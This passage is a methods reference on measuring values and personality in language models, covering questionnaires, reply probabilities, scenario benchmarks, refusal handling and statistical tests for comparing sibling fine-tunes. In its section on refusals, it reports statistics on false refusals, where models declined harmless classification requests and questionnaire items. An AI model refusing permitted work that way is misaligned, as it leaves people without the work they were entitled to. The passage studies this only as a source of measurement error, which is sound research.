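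### Questionnaires against the probabilities of replies

A classifier has to label free text, which is harder with ten values or five traits than with "for" and "against". Song and colleagues avoided this step by calculating how likely each model was to produce replies that people had already linked to values and traits.

The replies come from the Value Portrait dataset, which has 104 real queries, some put to chatbots and some sent to Reddit or an advice column, with five candidate replies each. In its validation study, 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and filled in short value and personality questionnaires. A reply received the tag "benevolence" if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with people's benevolence scores. To score a model on benevolence, the team averaged the log probabilities the model gave the tagged replies within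 each query, then averaged over the queries.

The table shows how well the resulting rankings of values and traits matched the questionnaire rankings, as average rank correlations over eight open models.

| | Between two questionnaires | Replies and longer questionnaire | Replies and shorter questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Traits | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The correlations behind these averages varied widely between models. For values, the correlation between replies and the longer questionnaire was 0.72 for the 72B Qwen 2.5 and −0.08 for the 30B Qwen3. The correlation between two questionnaires was also sometimes low, at 0.42 for the smaller GPT-OSS model. The gap between the columns remained after the team corrected for reply length.

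A low correlation can mean that two methods measure different things, or that one of them is unreliable. In psychometrics, the expected correlation between two measures of the same thing is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Assuming a reliability of 0.74 for the value questionnaires and 0.8 for the reply ranking, the expected correlation would be 0.77, and an observed 0.31 would show a real mismatch. If the reply ranking's reliability were 0.2, the expected correlation would be 0.38, and 0.31 would be close to what we'd see if both methods measured the same thing.

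Some of the team's results suggest a low figure. They calculated how much of the variation between items depends on which value or trait the item measures. On the longer questionnaires, this share was 53% for values and 49% for traits, well above the 23% and 9% expected by chance. For the replies, it was no higher than chance, so replies with the same tag differed from one another about as much as replies with random tags. The formula may add to the problem because it does not subtract a query's average. A value can therefore rank low because its replies belong to conversations that are hard to predict.

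Other results suggest that the replies do carry information. Replies with the same value tag resembled one another when people's ratings replaced the models' probabilities. Instruction tuning also moved the reply profiles of different models in broadly similar directions, which random noise would not do. The formula's weakness matters less when comparing siblings, because both models score the same replies and anything that makes a query unpredictable for both largely cancels out. However, a general change in confidence does not cancel out. If post-training concentrates one sibling's probability on a narrower style, most of the fixed replies will become less likely, whatever values they express.

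### Hiding what an item measures

Song and colleagues suspected that models answer questionnaires so consistently because they recognise what the items measure. They showed models an item and a definition and asked whether the two matched. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires and 0.09 on the Value Portrait replies.

They then rewrote all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to make it less obvious what each item measured. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the BFI-44, the share of variation that depended on the trait fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. On the value questionnaire, it fell from 53% to 43%. Only five models showed a drop there, and the change was not statistically significant. Agreement with the reply rankings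 rose on both questionnaires.

This supports the team's suspicion for personality and leaves it uncertain for values. A simpler explanation is that the new items may measure something slightly different. For example, many talkative people stop when the others do, so the rewritten item describes a more extreme person and hints at poor social judgement. Answers to items with more distinct content will also agree less with one another, even if recognition plays no part. People's answers to both versions would show how much of the drop comes from the rewriting itself.

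Persona prompts produced a similar contrast. The team told seven models to answer as, for example, an older person or someone on the political left, and compared the change in values with real group differences in the European Social Survey. The match averaged 0.60 for the longer questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies the models favoured, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A model can evidently report what such a person would tick without favouring replies that show the same pattern.

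### Choosing an action

Scenario questions ask what to do instead of what the model is like, but they keep a fixed list of answers, which makes them easy to score. For *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), Huang, Qin and colleagues collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote an action for each of Schwartz's ten values, and the team arranged the actions into 15,000 four-option questions. In one example, a parent complains that an ex-partner is introducing their son to a new girlfriend without discussing it first. The options include insisting on being consulted and proposing a meeting to clarify their agreement.

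Ten models from 2024 and 2025, five from US companies and five from Chinese companies, answered these questions and the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40). The correlation between a model's questionnaire score for each value and how often it chose actions reflecting that value averaged 0.32. It was 0.41 among 47 people who completed a shorter version, so the mismatch is not unique to language models.

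The team also had five models rewrite the instructions for each task. Between versions, the questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% of their average and the scenario results by 2.5%. Scenarios look like the more reliable format by this measure, but the comparison favours them in two ways:

- Each value appears as an option in about 6,000 scenario questions and has only about four items on the questionnaire, so far more noise averages out.
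- The questionnaire instructions differ in more than style. One asks the model to respond as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state, while another asks about its reasoning patterns and decision-making.

A low percentage is also useful only if the models differ from each other by more than that, and on the scenarios they hardly differed. Every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher, compared with more than 0.85 for most pairs on the questionnaire. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that training has given the models nearly the same values. But some actions may simply be better advice. Proposing a meeting is more sensible than insisting on one's rights as a parent, whatever one values. The average human choices correlated at 0.99 with the average model's, which supports this reading.

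Individual people varied much more, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98 across the two tasks. Some of that spread is sampling error, since each person answered about 107 scenarios, a number the team chose to keep the margin of error for a value's choice rate within 15 percentage points. This benchmark would probably show near-identical profiles for sibling fine-tunes, and a researcher could not tell whether their values were the same or the options were too easy. Dropping the questions on which every model picks the same action would help.

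### Errors in the open-ended format

Free writing is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is, but it has its own sources of error, so it can't be treated as the truth against which to check one. Some of these errors can create a difference between fine-tunes of the same base model.

The most obvious source of error is the classifier that labels the replies. In the Political Compass study, GPT-4 matched human labels for 99% of Mistral's replies and all of GPT-3.5's, in a sample of 200. Those replies were easy to label because the prompts demanded a clear stance and 79% of the replies disagreed with the proposition. In *IssueBench*, where replies could be balanced or hedged, the best of 13 candidate classifiers scored 0.77 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. Merging the "only" and "mostly" labels raised its score to 0.88. The classifier almost never confused "pro" with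 "con".

Classifier errors distort the comparison mainly when they affect one sibling more than the other, which can happen if the siblings write in different styles. Suppose both siblings argue for a policy in 60% of their posts. Sibling A writes plainly, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of its supporting posts. Sibling B adds caveats, and the classifier correctly labels 80% of its supporting posts and labels the rest neutral. Measured support is then 57% for A and 48% for B, even though both take the same side equally often. To detect this error, human readers should label a sample of posts from each sibling without knowing which one wrote them.

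The choice of topics also limits what a study can find. *IssueBench* started with 1.77 million user prompts, kept 32,100 that concerned political issues, and grouped 19,600 of these into 396 clusters. Removing spam, toxic requests and other unsuitable clusters left 212 issues. An issue with fewer than 15 similar prompts could not form a cluster. This is a sensible way to find out what users ask about, but it may miss differences between fine-tunes of one base model on issues users seldom raise. Without the two Chinese issues, *IssueBench* would have missed the clearest differences between its models.

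Fixed replies, as in Value Portrait, don't need a classifier, but the model may never write them on its own. Song and colleagues checked this by having each model write ten replies to every query, then ranking them together with the five fixed replies by probability. The most likely fixed reply had a median rank of 4, which is respectable for the best of five, but the other four ranked lower and also count towards the scores. Post-training could change what a fine-tune usually writes while barely changing the order of these less likely replies.

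### When two siblings differ in one format only

When two formats give different results, one may be wrong because it picks up a response bias, a recognisable item or a classifier's mistakes. Or both may be right about different things, such as how a model describes itself and what it recommends. There is evidence for both explanations. In the Political Compass study, the answers that changed between formats went only from "agree" to "disagree", which suggests an error in at least one format. But the link between stated values and chosen actions is weak in people as well as models, which suggests that those two measures really do differ.

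Two fine-tunes of one base model can answer a questionnaire differently but write alike, and negating the questionnaire's statements can help explain why. Suppose model A agrees that "the rich should pay more tax" under nine of ten wordings and model B under four, but each argues for higher taxes in seven of ten blog posts. If A also agrees with "the rich should *not* pay more tax" under nine wordings and B under four, the questionnaire measured a difference in how readily they agree, and their views on tax may be the same. If A instead agrees with the negated statement under one wording and B under six, they do give different opinions when asked directly. Post-training has then changed how they answer direct questions, but there is no sign yet that it has changed their writing.

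Two siblings may instead match on the form but differ in their blog posts. The form may be too coarse, since a model that mildly favours a tax and one that strongly favours it can both choose "agree". Or the classifier may have wrongly classified caveats as neutrality. If human readers confirm the difference and a form with finer options still shows none, the better conclusion is that post-training changed how the model writes about the subject without changing its answers to questions about it. Claims about political slant in writing should then rest on the posts. Röttger and colleagues similarly advise testing models in the setting that prompted the concern and limiting claims to that setting.

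An apparent match between two fine-tunes needs as much scrutiny as a difference. If seven out of ten posts from each show the trait being measured, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 40 percentage points, so their writing could still differ considerably. With 1,000 independent posts each, the margin would be about four points.

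## What do refusals and unusable answers do to a score?

A model may not answer every item on a scale. If one fine-tune answers ten extraversion items and another answers six, their averages come from different sets of items. The second fine-tune may score higher only because of the items it skipped.

### Kinds of unusable answer

The table gives invented replies to the item "I see myself as someone who is talkative", which the model should answer with a number from 1 to 5.

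| Class | Reply | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm an AI, so I can't describe my personality." | The model declines to choose |
| Hedge | "It depends on the topic. Maybe 2, maybe 4." | The model settles on no single option |
| Malformed reply | "8" | The number is not on the scale |
| Truncated reply | "That's an interesting question. As a language" | The reply hits the length limit before it reaches a number |
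| Constant answer | "3", here and for every other item | The number is valid but does not depend on the item |

Separating refusals, truncated replies and malformed replies helps because they have different causes. Raising the length limit fixes truncation without changing what the model was going to answer. Constrained decoding prevents malformed replies, but it also makes a model give a number when it would have refused.

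*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) classifies replies from eight models in a similar way, with extra classes for deflections and technical errors. Five of the models gave a readable answer more than 97% of the time. But when the questions asked for an exchange rate between two outcomes, only 71.9% of answers were valid and 8.6% were refusals. More than two thirds of the unusable answers to those questions were not refusals.

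A model can answer a question without refusing and still give an invalid reply. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), a Llama model sometimes answered 8 or 9 on a scale that ended below 8, and the researchers excluded 24 of its 989 completed questionnaires.

Five models in Meyer and colleagues' panel each gave the same answer to every question. This is the hardest kind of unusable answer to notice because the data look complete, and on a balanced scale the score looks like a moderate personality. Counting how often each fine-tune gives each answer is enough to catch it.

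### Why siblings differ in their willingness to answer

Fine-tunes of one base model share most of their knowledge, but during post-training each learns to answer questions and then learns which ones to decline. Their missing answers can therefore differ even when their opinions are the same.

The difference is largest between a base model and its own instruction-tuned version. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, asked both kinds of model to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to hire a described job applicant. They sampled 200 replies per prompt. This table shows the percentage of unusable replies.

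| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74.9% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.5% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.2% | 0.0% |

The base models often didn't follow the answer format or listed several options, even though their prompt ended with "My response number is". A few of the unusable replies from the instruction-tuned models were refusals to make a hiring decision. Only a quarter of the base Mistral's replies were usable, so any score for it is based on that quarter. The share of unusable replies also depends on the task. It was only 11.0% for the same model when it had to decide whether to invite someone to view a flat.

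*The One-Word Census* (2026) followed OLMo 3.1 32B through its training stages and compared its answers with those of 105 other models. The share of its answers that matched the most common answer rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.54 after SFT. Part of that rise came from the model learning to answer at all, so a large change from base to SFT is weak evidence of a change in opinion.

Two finished chat models can both answer questions, but they may still refuse different requests. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied one DPO recipe to six closely related models. Their refusal rates were within a few points of one another after SFT but diverged under DPO. The six differ in the last part of their pretraining, so they aren't siblings in the sense used here, and the refusals were mostly of harmful requests rather than questionnaire items. The result still shows that two models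 can have different refusal habits after the same preference training.

Refusals also tend to concentrate on certain questions or respondents. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer an abortion survey as 627 described people. Only Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused, and it did so for 8% to 10% of the people in each run. It refused to answer as 75% of the people whose race was given as "Other", compared with 8% of white people. The remaining answers came from a noticeably different group of respondents.

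### First tokens and written answers

Reading token probabilities can hide refusals completely. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this method with written replies for six chat models from 2023. They used 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues and showed each with its options in ten orders. The first-token answer was the option letter with the highest probability. A classifier with 99% accuracy matched each written reply to an option or marked it as a refusal.

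The two answers differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the 7B Llama 2 chat model and in as few as 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals explained part of the mismatch, but a considerable share remained without them.

Wang and colleagues also varied how strictly they asked for an answer. They told the model to select one option in the mildest instruction, to give only a single letter in a stricter one, and to start with a single letter in the strictest. Five of the six models refused most often under the mildest instruction. The exception, Llama2-7b-Chat, had the highest refusal rate, at 51.4%. A researcher using first-token probabilities could still have recorded an answer to every question for this model without knowing that it had refused about half of them.

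A fourth instruction included a sample question, answered "C", to prevent malformed replies. The example led the first-token method to give "C" about 85% of the time for the 70B Llama 2, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction. The model's written answers were spread more evenly.

For five of the models, written answers were more consistent across option orders than first-token answers. This favours reading the text, but the consistency may partly reflect refusals, because a model that refuses the same question in all ten orders is perfectly consistent without having expressed an opinion.

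### Stricter instructions

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests, in 16 open instruction-tuned models. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, how polite a text was and how offensive it was. Most prompts asked how a certain kind of person, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman, would classify the text. There were three levels of pressure:

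- Unforced prompts asked for a label and allowed an explanation.
- Semi-forced prompts added "Only answer with the label."
- Forced prompts also told the model that it had to pick one of the options.

Newer Llama models refused much less than older ones. On the offensiveness task, the refusal rate fell from 87.4% for the 13B Llama 2 to 0.1% for the 3B Llama 3.2. But the trend doesn't hold for every developer. Google's first Gemma models almost never refused, while the 9B Gemma 2 refused 13.2% of the time.

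Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues concluded that models refuse more when nothing forces them to answer. Their published averages support this for some models and contradict it for others. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming each level of pressure had the same number of prompts.

| Model | All prompts | Unforced | Semi-forced and forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76.5% | 60.9% | 84% |
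| Llama 2 13B | 87.4% | 74.3% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 54.6% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 17.3% | 52.0% | about 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% | 39.7% | about 0% |

Under pressure, Qwen and Gemma almost stopped refusing, but both Llama 2 models refused more. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the mildest instruction did not produce the most refusals in Llama2-7b-Chat.

If pressure to answer lowers refusals in one model and raises them in another, its average effect is small. This may also explain why Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ranked the prompt last among the causes of refusal, behind the model, the task and the persona. For a comparison of siblings, it matters most whether the same instruction affects both in the same way, and an average over models can't show that.

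The refusal counts are approximate because the team identified refusals by their opening words. One of these was "No,", which could also begin an ordinary answer to a question such as "Would a Muslim person classify…".

### Unanswered items in 2026

Newer models still refuse some items. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires with 157 items in total to nine models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model completed them five times in English and five in Chinese. The prompt told models to answer "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI. An unanswered item could therefore mean that the model had written "N/A" as instructed, refused, or written something unreadable.

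Overall, 13.3% of items had no answer. The rate was 17.2% in English and 9.5% in Chinese, and every model left more items unanswered in English. Kimi-K2 left 34.1% unanswered in English and 6.5% in Chinese. Models from the same product family also differed. Gemini 2.5 Flash left 16.8% of items unanswered, and its Lite version left 1.9%.

Unanswered items were concentrated in the kind of questionnaire that most sibling comparisons use. In the Big Five inventory, models left 27.4% of the emotional stability items and 24.9% of the extraversion items unanswered. Models can more easily deny enjoying cruelty than say whether they have moods, and they skipped fewer than 3.4% of the items on sadistic impulses and on social dominance.

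Shao and colleagues could identify which of the nine models had filled in a questionnaire from the pattern of unanswered items alone. They were right 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the statistical method, compared with 11% for guessing, so the pattern of unanswered items is far from random.

These rates understate how often the models declined. The team asked each item up to five times and kept the first valid answer. If a model declines an item half the time and its attempts are independent, it declines all five only about 0.5⁵ = 3% of the time, so its record looks almost as complete as that of a fine-tune that always answers. The limit of 32 tokens per reply has the opposite effect, because a model that explains itself before answering may run out of tokens.

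The team repeated the study with slightly different wording, such as "Please complete the following" instead of "You are now completing". The share of unanswered items changed most on the Big Five inventory. But the first version ran in April 2026 and the second in June, so updates to the models could have caused some of the change.

### A ten-item scale with four refusals

Suppose two fine-tunes, A and B, take a ten-item scale, with each item scored from 1 to 5 and averaged over several wordings. A answers all ten items and has a mean of 4.0. B answers six, with a mean of 4.2, and refuses the other four under every wording.

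If the researcher drops the refusals, B scores 0.2 points above A. If the researcher scores each refusal as 3, the midpoint, B's score is (6 × 4.2 + 4 × 3)/10 = 3.72, which is 0.28 below A.

Without an assumption about the missing answers, B's score can only be narrowed to a range:

- Lowest: (6 × 4.2 + 4 × 1)/10 = 2.92
- Highest: (6 × 4.2 + 4 × 5)/10 = 4.52

A's 4.0 lies inside this range, so the data don't determine which sibling scores higher. B is ahead only if its four missing answers would have averaged more than 3.7.

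Refusals can make two fine-tunes score differently even if they are otherwise identical. Suppose a scale has ten items, half of them reverse-keyed, and fine-tunes A and B both have a trait level of 4.0 and a response bias of +0.3. Each would average 4.3 on the forward-keyed items and, after flipping, 3.7 on the reverse-keyed ones. A answers everything and scores 4.0. If B refuses four of the five reverse-keyed items, perhaps because they describe something unpleasant, its mean is (5 × 4.3 + 3.7)/6 = 4.2. The bias no longer cancels out because B answered more forward-keyed items than reverse-keyed ones, so it shows up as a difference in the trait.

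On a five-point scale, the range of possible scores is four times as wide as the share of missing answers. In this example, even one refusal would be too many. If B answered nine of the ten items with a mean of 4.2, its score could be anywhere from 3.88 to 4.28.

### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | Result for B | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the refused items for B only | 4.20 | B would have averaged 4.2 on them too |
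| Fill in the midpoint | 3.72 | A refusal means a neutral answer |
| Force an answer | Depends on B's forced answers | Pressure produces an answer without changing it |
| Read token probabilities | Depends on B's probabilities | The options' relative probabilities show what B would have chosen |
| Report refusals separately, with a range | 40% refused; 2.92 to 4.52 | The missing answers would have been between 1 and 5 |

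Researchers often drop unanswered items, which can noticeably distort a result. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a Mistral model declined to answer 42% of questions about Swiss referendums when the questions were brief and in Romansh, and this inflated its share of "yes" votes.

Dropping the refused items for both siblings is safer, because both scores then come from the same questions. In the example with identical siblings, A also averages 4.2 on the six items that B answered, so the false gap disappears. But the comparison then leaves out any question that either sibling refused, and those may be the most interesting ones. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) removed every survey question that at least one model had completely refused. Two of the removed questions were also the ones that people most often left unanswered. One asked people to place themselves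 on a left-right scale, and the other asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment.

Keeping only the models that answered every item of a questionnaire can leave very little data when there are many models. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) used this rule with 50 models. Less than 5% of all the answers in the archive were missing, but only two models had answered every item of one questionnaire, the COPE.

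Scoring each refusal as the midpoint of the scale keeps all the items but makes the fine-tune that refuses more look more moderate. This would be reasonable if models refused mainly when they had no preference, but a model that has learned to avoid a sensitive subject may still have a strong preference about it.

Forcing an answer affects fine-tunes of the same base model unequally, as it did with the two Mistral fine-tunes in the Political Compass study. Asking again until the model complies is a milder form of forcing. The score then reflects only the attempts in which the model complied, and those may not be typical.

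Token probabilities have the same problem in a less obvious form. Suppose the first token of B's reply has a 0.95 probability of being "I", as in "I'm an AI", a 0.04 probability of being "4", and a 0.01 probability of being "2". If the researcher rescales the probabilities of the two digits to add up to 1, the score is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6. That score describes only the 5% of replies that would have begun with a digit, so the total probability on valid options should appear beside it. Ahnert and colleagues also found that probability-based methods were more likely to give invalid answers, especially with reasoning models. They counted invalid answers as wrong, which makes sense for predicting how a person voted but not for scoring a self-description, because it has no correct answer.

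Reporting refusals as a separate result requires the fewest assumptions. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias in questions about international conflicts, lists each model's full and partial refusals. It also recalculates its bias measure using only pairs of replies in which neither reply refuses or rejects the question's premise. A comparison of siblings could likewise report each sibling's rate for every class of unusable answer, the scores on the items both answered, and the possible range. If post-training has made B decline four questions that A answers, that is a real difference in behaviour, even when the trait scores can't be compared.

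A refusal rate needs the same checks as a score before anyone treats it as a property of the model. In the Swiss referendum study, Gemini refused 98% of the German questions in their brief form and 13% when the prompt gave the full context.

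## How can a difference between two siblings be tested against measurement noise?

Suppose both siblings have answered every item and one scores 0.25 points higher on extraversion. To find out whether that gap would persist with a new set of equivalent prompts, a researcher has to separate the parts of a score that the siblings share from the parts specific to each.

### What cancels and what remains

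It helps to write each answer as a sum:

answer = overall average + model + prompt + item + interactions + sampling error

A model-by-prompt interaction is the part of a prompt change's effect that depends on the model. In the invented example from the start of this reference, reversing the options lowered sibling A's score by 0.5 and raised sibling B's by 0.1. The average change, −0.2, is the shared prompt effect. The remaining −0.3 for A and +0.3 for B are the interaction.

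If both siblings receive the same prompts and items, subtracting one score from the other removes everything they share.

| Part of the answer | Example | In the difference between siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A is more extraverted under every prompt | Remains, and is what the researcher wants to know |
| Prompt | One wording raises both siblings' scores | Cancels |
| Item | Both agree more with one item than another | Cancels |
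| Prompt × item | One wording makes an item sound more attractive to both | Cancels |
| Model × prompt | One wording raises A's score only | Remains, and shrinks with more prompts |
| Model × item | A agrees unusually strongly with one item | Remains, and shrinks only with more items |
| Sampling error | A random draw gives 4 instead of 3 | Remains, and shrinks with more draws |

An effect that depends on model, prompt and item together also remains. When the items are fixed, its average across the scale's items adds to the model-by-prompt interaction.

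For a fixed set of items, the variance of the difference is

2 × (interaction variance / number of prompts + sampling variance / total number of draws)

A draw is one complete run through the scale, and each sibling's total covers all prompts. The 2 appears in the formula because each sibling contributes its own noise. The formula assumes that the two siblings' interactions are independent and equally variable.

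If the interaction between model and prompt has a standard deviation (SD) of 0.30 points, and sampling error is ignored, the difference between two siblings tested with the same prompt has an SD of √(2 × 0.09) = 0.42. Averaging over 20 shared prompts reduces this to √(2 × 0.09/20) = 0.095. If two papers each tested one of the siblings, and each used a single but different prompt, the prompt effect common to both siblings would no longer cancel. If that effect also has an SD of 0.30, the difference has an SD of √(2 × (0.09 + 0.09)) = 0.60.

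| Design | SD of the difference | Smallest observed gap significant at 5% | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate papers, a different prompt in each | 0.60 | 1.18 | 1.68 |
| The same single prompt | 0.42 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| The same 20 prompts | 0.095 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The single-prompt designs could detect only very large differences in personality. With 20 prompts, a true gap of 0.25 would be significant about three times in four. The table overstates what the single-prompt designs can detect because it assumes the researcher already knows the size of the interaction, which nobody can estimate from one prompt.

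These numbers are hypothetical but plausible. Together, the two effects give one model's scores an SD of 0.42 across prompts, which is within the range of 0.38 to 0.44 that Huang and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5-Turbo. How much of this spread two siblings share will vary from pair to pair. Adding prompts also does not reduce a response bias that is the same under every prompt.

### Repeating one prompt a hundred times

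Many studies repeat one prompt at a temperature above 0 and calculate a confidence interval from the repetitions. Suppose the sampling standard deviation (SD) of one run through the scale is 0.20. With 100 runs per sibling, the standard error of the difference (the SD that an estimate would have over repeated studies) would be √(2 × 0.04/100) ≈ 0.028, and the 95% interval would be about ±0.06.

That interval is correct for this one prompt. As an estimate of the average difference across equivalent prompts, the result still has a standard error of 0.42, fifteen times the one used for the interval. If the siblings were equal on average across prompts, this researcher would find a significant difference about nine times in ten. Spreading the same 100 runs over 20 prompts, five runs each, reduces the standard error to 0.10.

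The narrow interval is right for a developer who will only ever use that prompt. It is too narrow to support the conclusion "A is more extraverted than B" without specifying the prompt.

Other kinds of evaluation have the same problem. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones in applications to safety and political ideology. Adding items made the usual intervals less trustworthy, because the intervals kept narrowing while the error from prompts and other design choices stayed the same size.

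In the safety application, other language models judged the replies, and the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, all the terms involving prompts together explained 2.7%. Prompts seem to matter more for personality items. Schwager and colleagues attributed more than half of the explained variation on most BFI items to prompt artifacts. Messing recommends a small pilot to find out which source of variance matters before spending the budget, which seems wise for questionnaires too.

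### When items count as a sample

The calculation so far treats the items as fixed. That suits the claim "A scores higher than B on the BFI's extraversion scale", because the scale always has the same eight items. "A is more extraverted than B" is a broader claim. Another inventory would measure extraversion with other items, so for this claim the eight items are a sample and the model-by-item interaction counts as noise.

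The variance of the difference then also includes 2 × (model-by-item variance / number of items). If the model-by-item SD is 0.5 points, the standard error with 20 prompts rises from 0.095 to 0.27 for an eight-item scale and to 0.13 for a 60-item scale. The standard error for the eight-item scale cannot fall below 0.25, however many prompts are used.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends treating benchmark questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. It also warns about related questions, because allowing for clusters of them made some standard errors more than three times as large. Prompts can form clusters too. If a researcher writes four instructions and makes five light paraphrases of each, the result may be closer to four independent prompts than to 20.

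An interval calculated by resampling test items doesn't account for variation between prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling its 225 short scenarios. This assumes the scenarios were chosen in a way that represents a wider range of situations. The benchmark doesn't cover variation between prompts, so two siblings with well-separated intervals could still swap ranks under a new instruction.

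### Generalisability theory

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a method from educational testing for dividing a score's variance among its sources. Facets are the conditions that could have been different, such as prompts, items or raters. Researchers estimate how much variance each facet and each interaction contributes, then use these estimates to calculate a generalisability coefficient, the share of variance in the measured scores that would recur with a new sample of conditions.

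For a trait score with fixed items, the coefficient is

model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of prompts + sampling variance / total number of draws)

Suppose the true scores of a group of siblings have an SD of 0.15, the interaction SD is 0.30 as before, and sampling error is negligible. With one prompt, the coefficient is 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.09) = 0.20, so four fifths of the variance in the siblings' observed scores would not recur with a different prompt. With 20 prompts, the coefficient rises to 0.83.

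The coefficient also depends on how much the models differ. If a panel drew models from many families and their true scores had an SD of 0.60, one prompt would be enough for a coefficient of 0.80. A questionnaire that reliably separates Llama from Qwen may therefore fail to separate two fine-tunes of Llama, even though the noise is the same size.

This version of the coefficient is for comparing models that received the same prompts. When a score is compared with one from another paper, the denominator should also include the shared prompt effect, which lowers the one-prompt figure in the example from 0.20 to 0.11.

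A decision study uses the estimated variances to predict how precise a design would be before it is run. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* projected that doubling its five repeats would raise its coefficient from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling its five question formats would raise it to 0.52. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, however, trying more prompts would not have removed most of the error. Hardy and Kim (2026) compared 16 language models' ratings of primary school maths lessons with how much the pupils learned, and found that the choice of model and prompting strategy reliably accounted for only 15% of the error.

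Coefficients estimated from a handful of models are very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated one from five models and got 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. With only two siblings, the estimate of model variance depends entirely on a single difference, so it is better to test that difference directly.

### A test that flips signs

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, developed a test for a slightly different comparison. Companies have started asking language models to play consumers and react to two messages. In the paper's example, a model plays shoppers of different ages and occupations and answers "Yes" or "No" to buying sneakers or boots. Each product request is worded in several ways.

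To use their test on siblings, put the two models in place of the two messages and the questionnaire items in place of the shoppers:

1. Give both siblings the same prompts and calculate each sibling's scale score under each prompt.
2. Subtract B's score from A's for every prompt, then average these differences.
3. Flip the signs of a random selection of the differences and average again. Repeat this many times, or go through every possible combination of signs.
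4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the original one.

If the siblings don't differ, which one is called A under any given prompt is arbitrary, so each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign.

Suppose six prompts give differences of 0.35, 0.10, 0.42, −0.08, 0.21 and 0.15, which average 0.19. Of the 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of signs, four give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, so *p* = 4/64 ≈ 0.06. A paired t-test on the same six numbers gives a *p* just under 0.05. Although A scored higher under five of the six prompts, six are too few to establish whether the siblings differ.

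The important step is to average over items first, so that each prompt contributes one number. Ordinary paired tests, such as the sign test, would treat each shopper (or item) as independent evidence. But a paraphrase that makes one shopper more willing to buy tends to do the same to the others, so 50 shoppers' responses to one phrasing are much weaker evidence than 50 independent responses.

To measure false positives, Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of the sneaker request into two halves and compared them as if they were different products. A valid test at the 5% level should find a difference about 5% of the time. The table shows the range of false positive rates across nine Mistral and Qwen models and three combinations of paraphrases and repeats. It leaves out a tenth model that always answered "Yes".

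| Test | False positives with 10 shoppers | False positives with 50 shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 0–32% | 31–72% |
| Sign-flipping test | 1–8% | 2–8% |

The sign test got worse with more shoppers, for the same reason that Messing's usual intervals got worse with more items.

These rates don't carry over directly to siblings. In the equations Helm and Priebe print, both messages receive the same paraphrase effect, which would cancel in every difference, so the sign test would be valid. In their experiment, the two halves had different paraphrases, so the effect did not cancel. Siblings that receive identical prompts are closer to the printed equations. The sign test can still fail for them if a wording moves many of one sibling's items in the same direction, and how badly it fails depends on the size of this model-by-prompt interaction.

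The sign-flipping test requires that the prompts be independent and that, if the siblings don't truly differ, the measured differences be equally likely to fall on either side of zero. The prompts must also be equivalent, which is partly a matter of judgement. For example, the 50 sneaker paraphrases include "running shoes" and "casual sneakers", and a shopper might want one and not the other. For questionnaires, Messing's useful rule is that variants should keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method.

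The test also needs at least six prompts to reach *p* < 0.05. With five, there are 32 combinations of signs, and two of them (the original and its mirror image) always give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so *p* can't be lower than 2/32 = 0.0625. Helm and Priebe report significant results with five paraphrases, presumably because they drew the combinations at random, which lets an estimated p-value fall below its true minimum.

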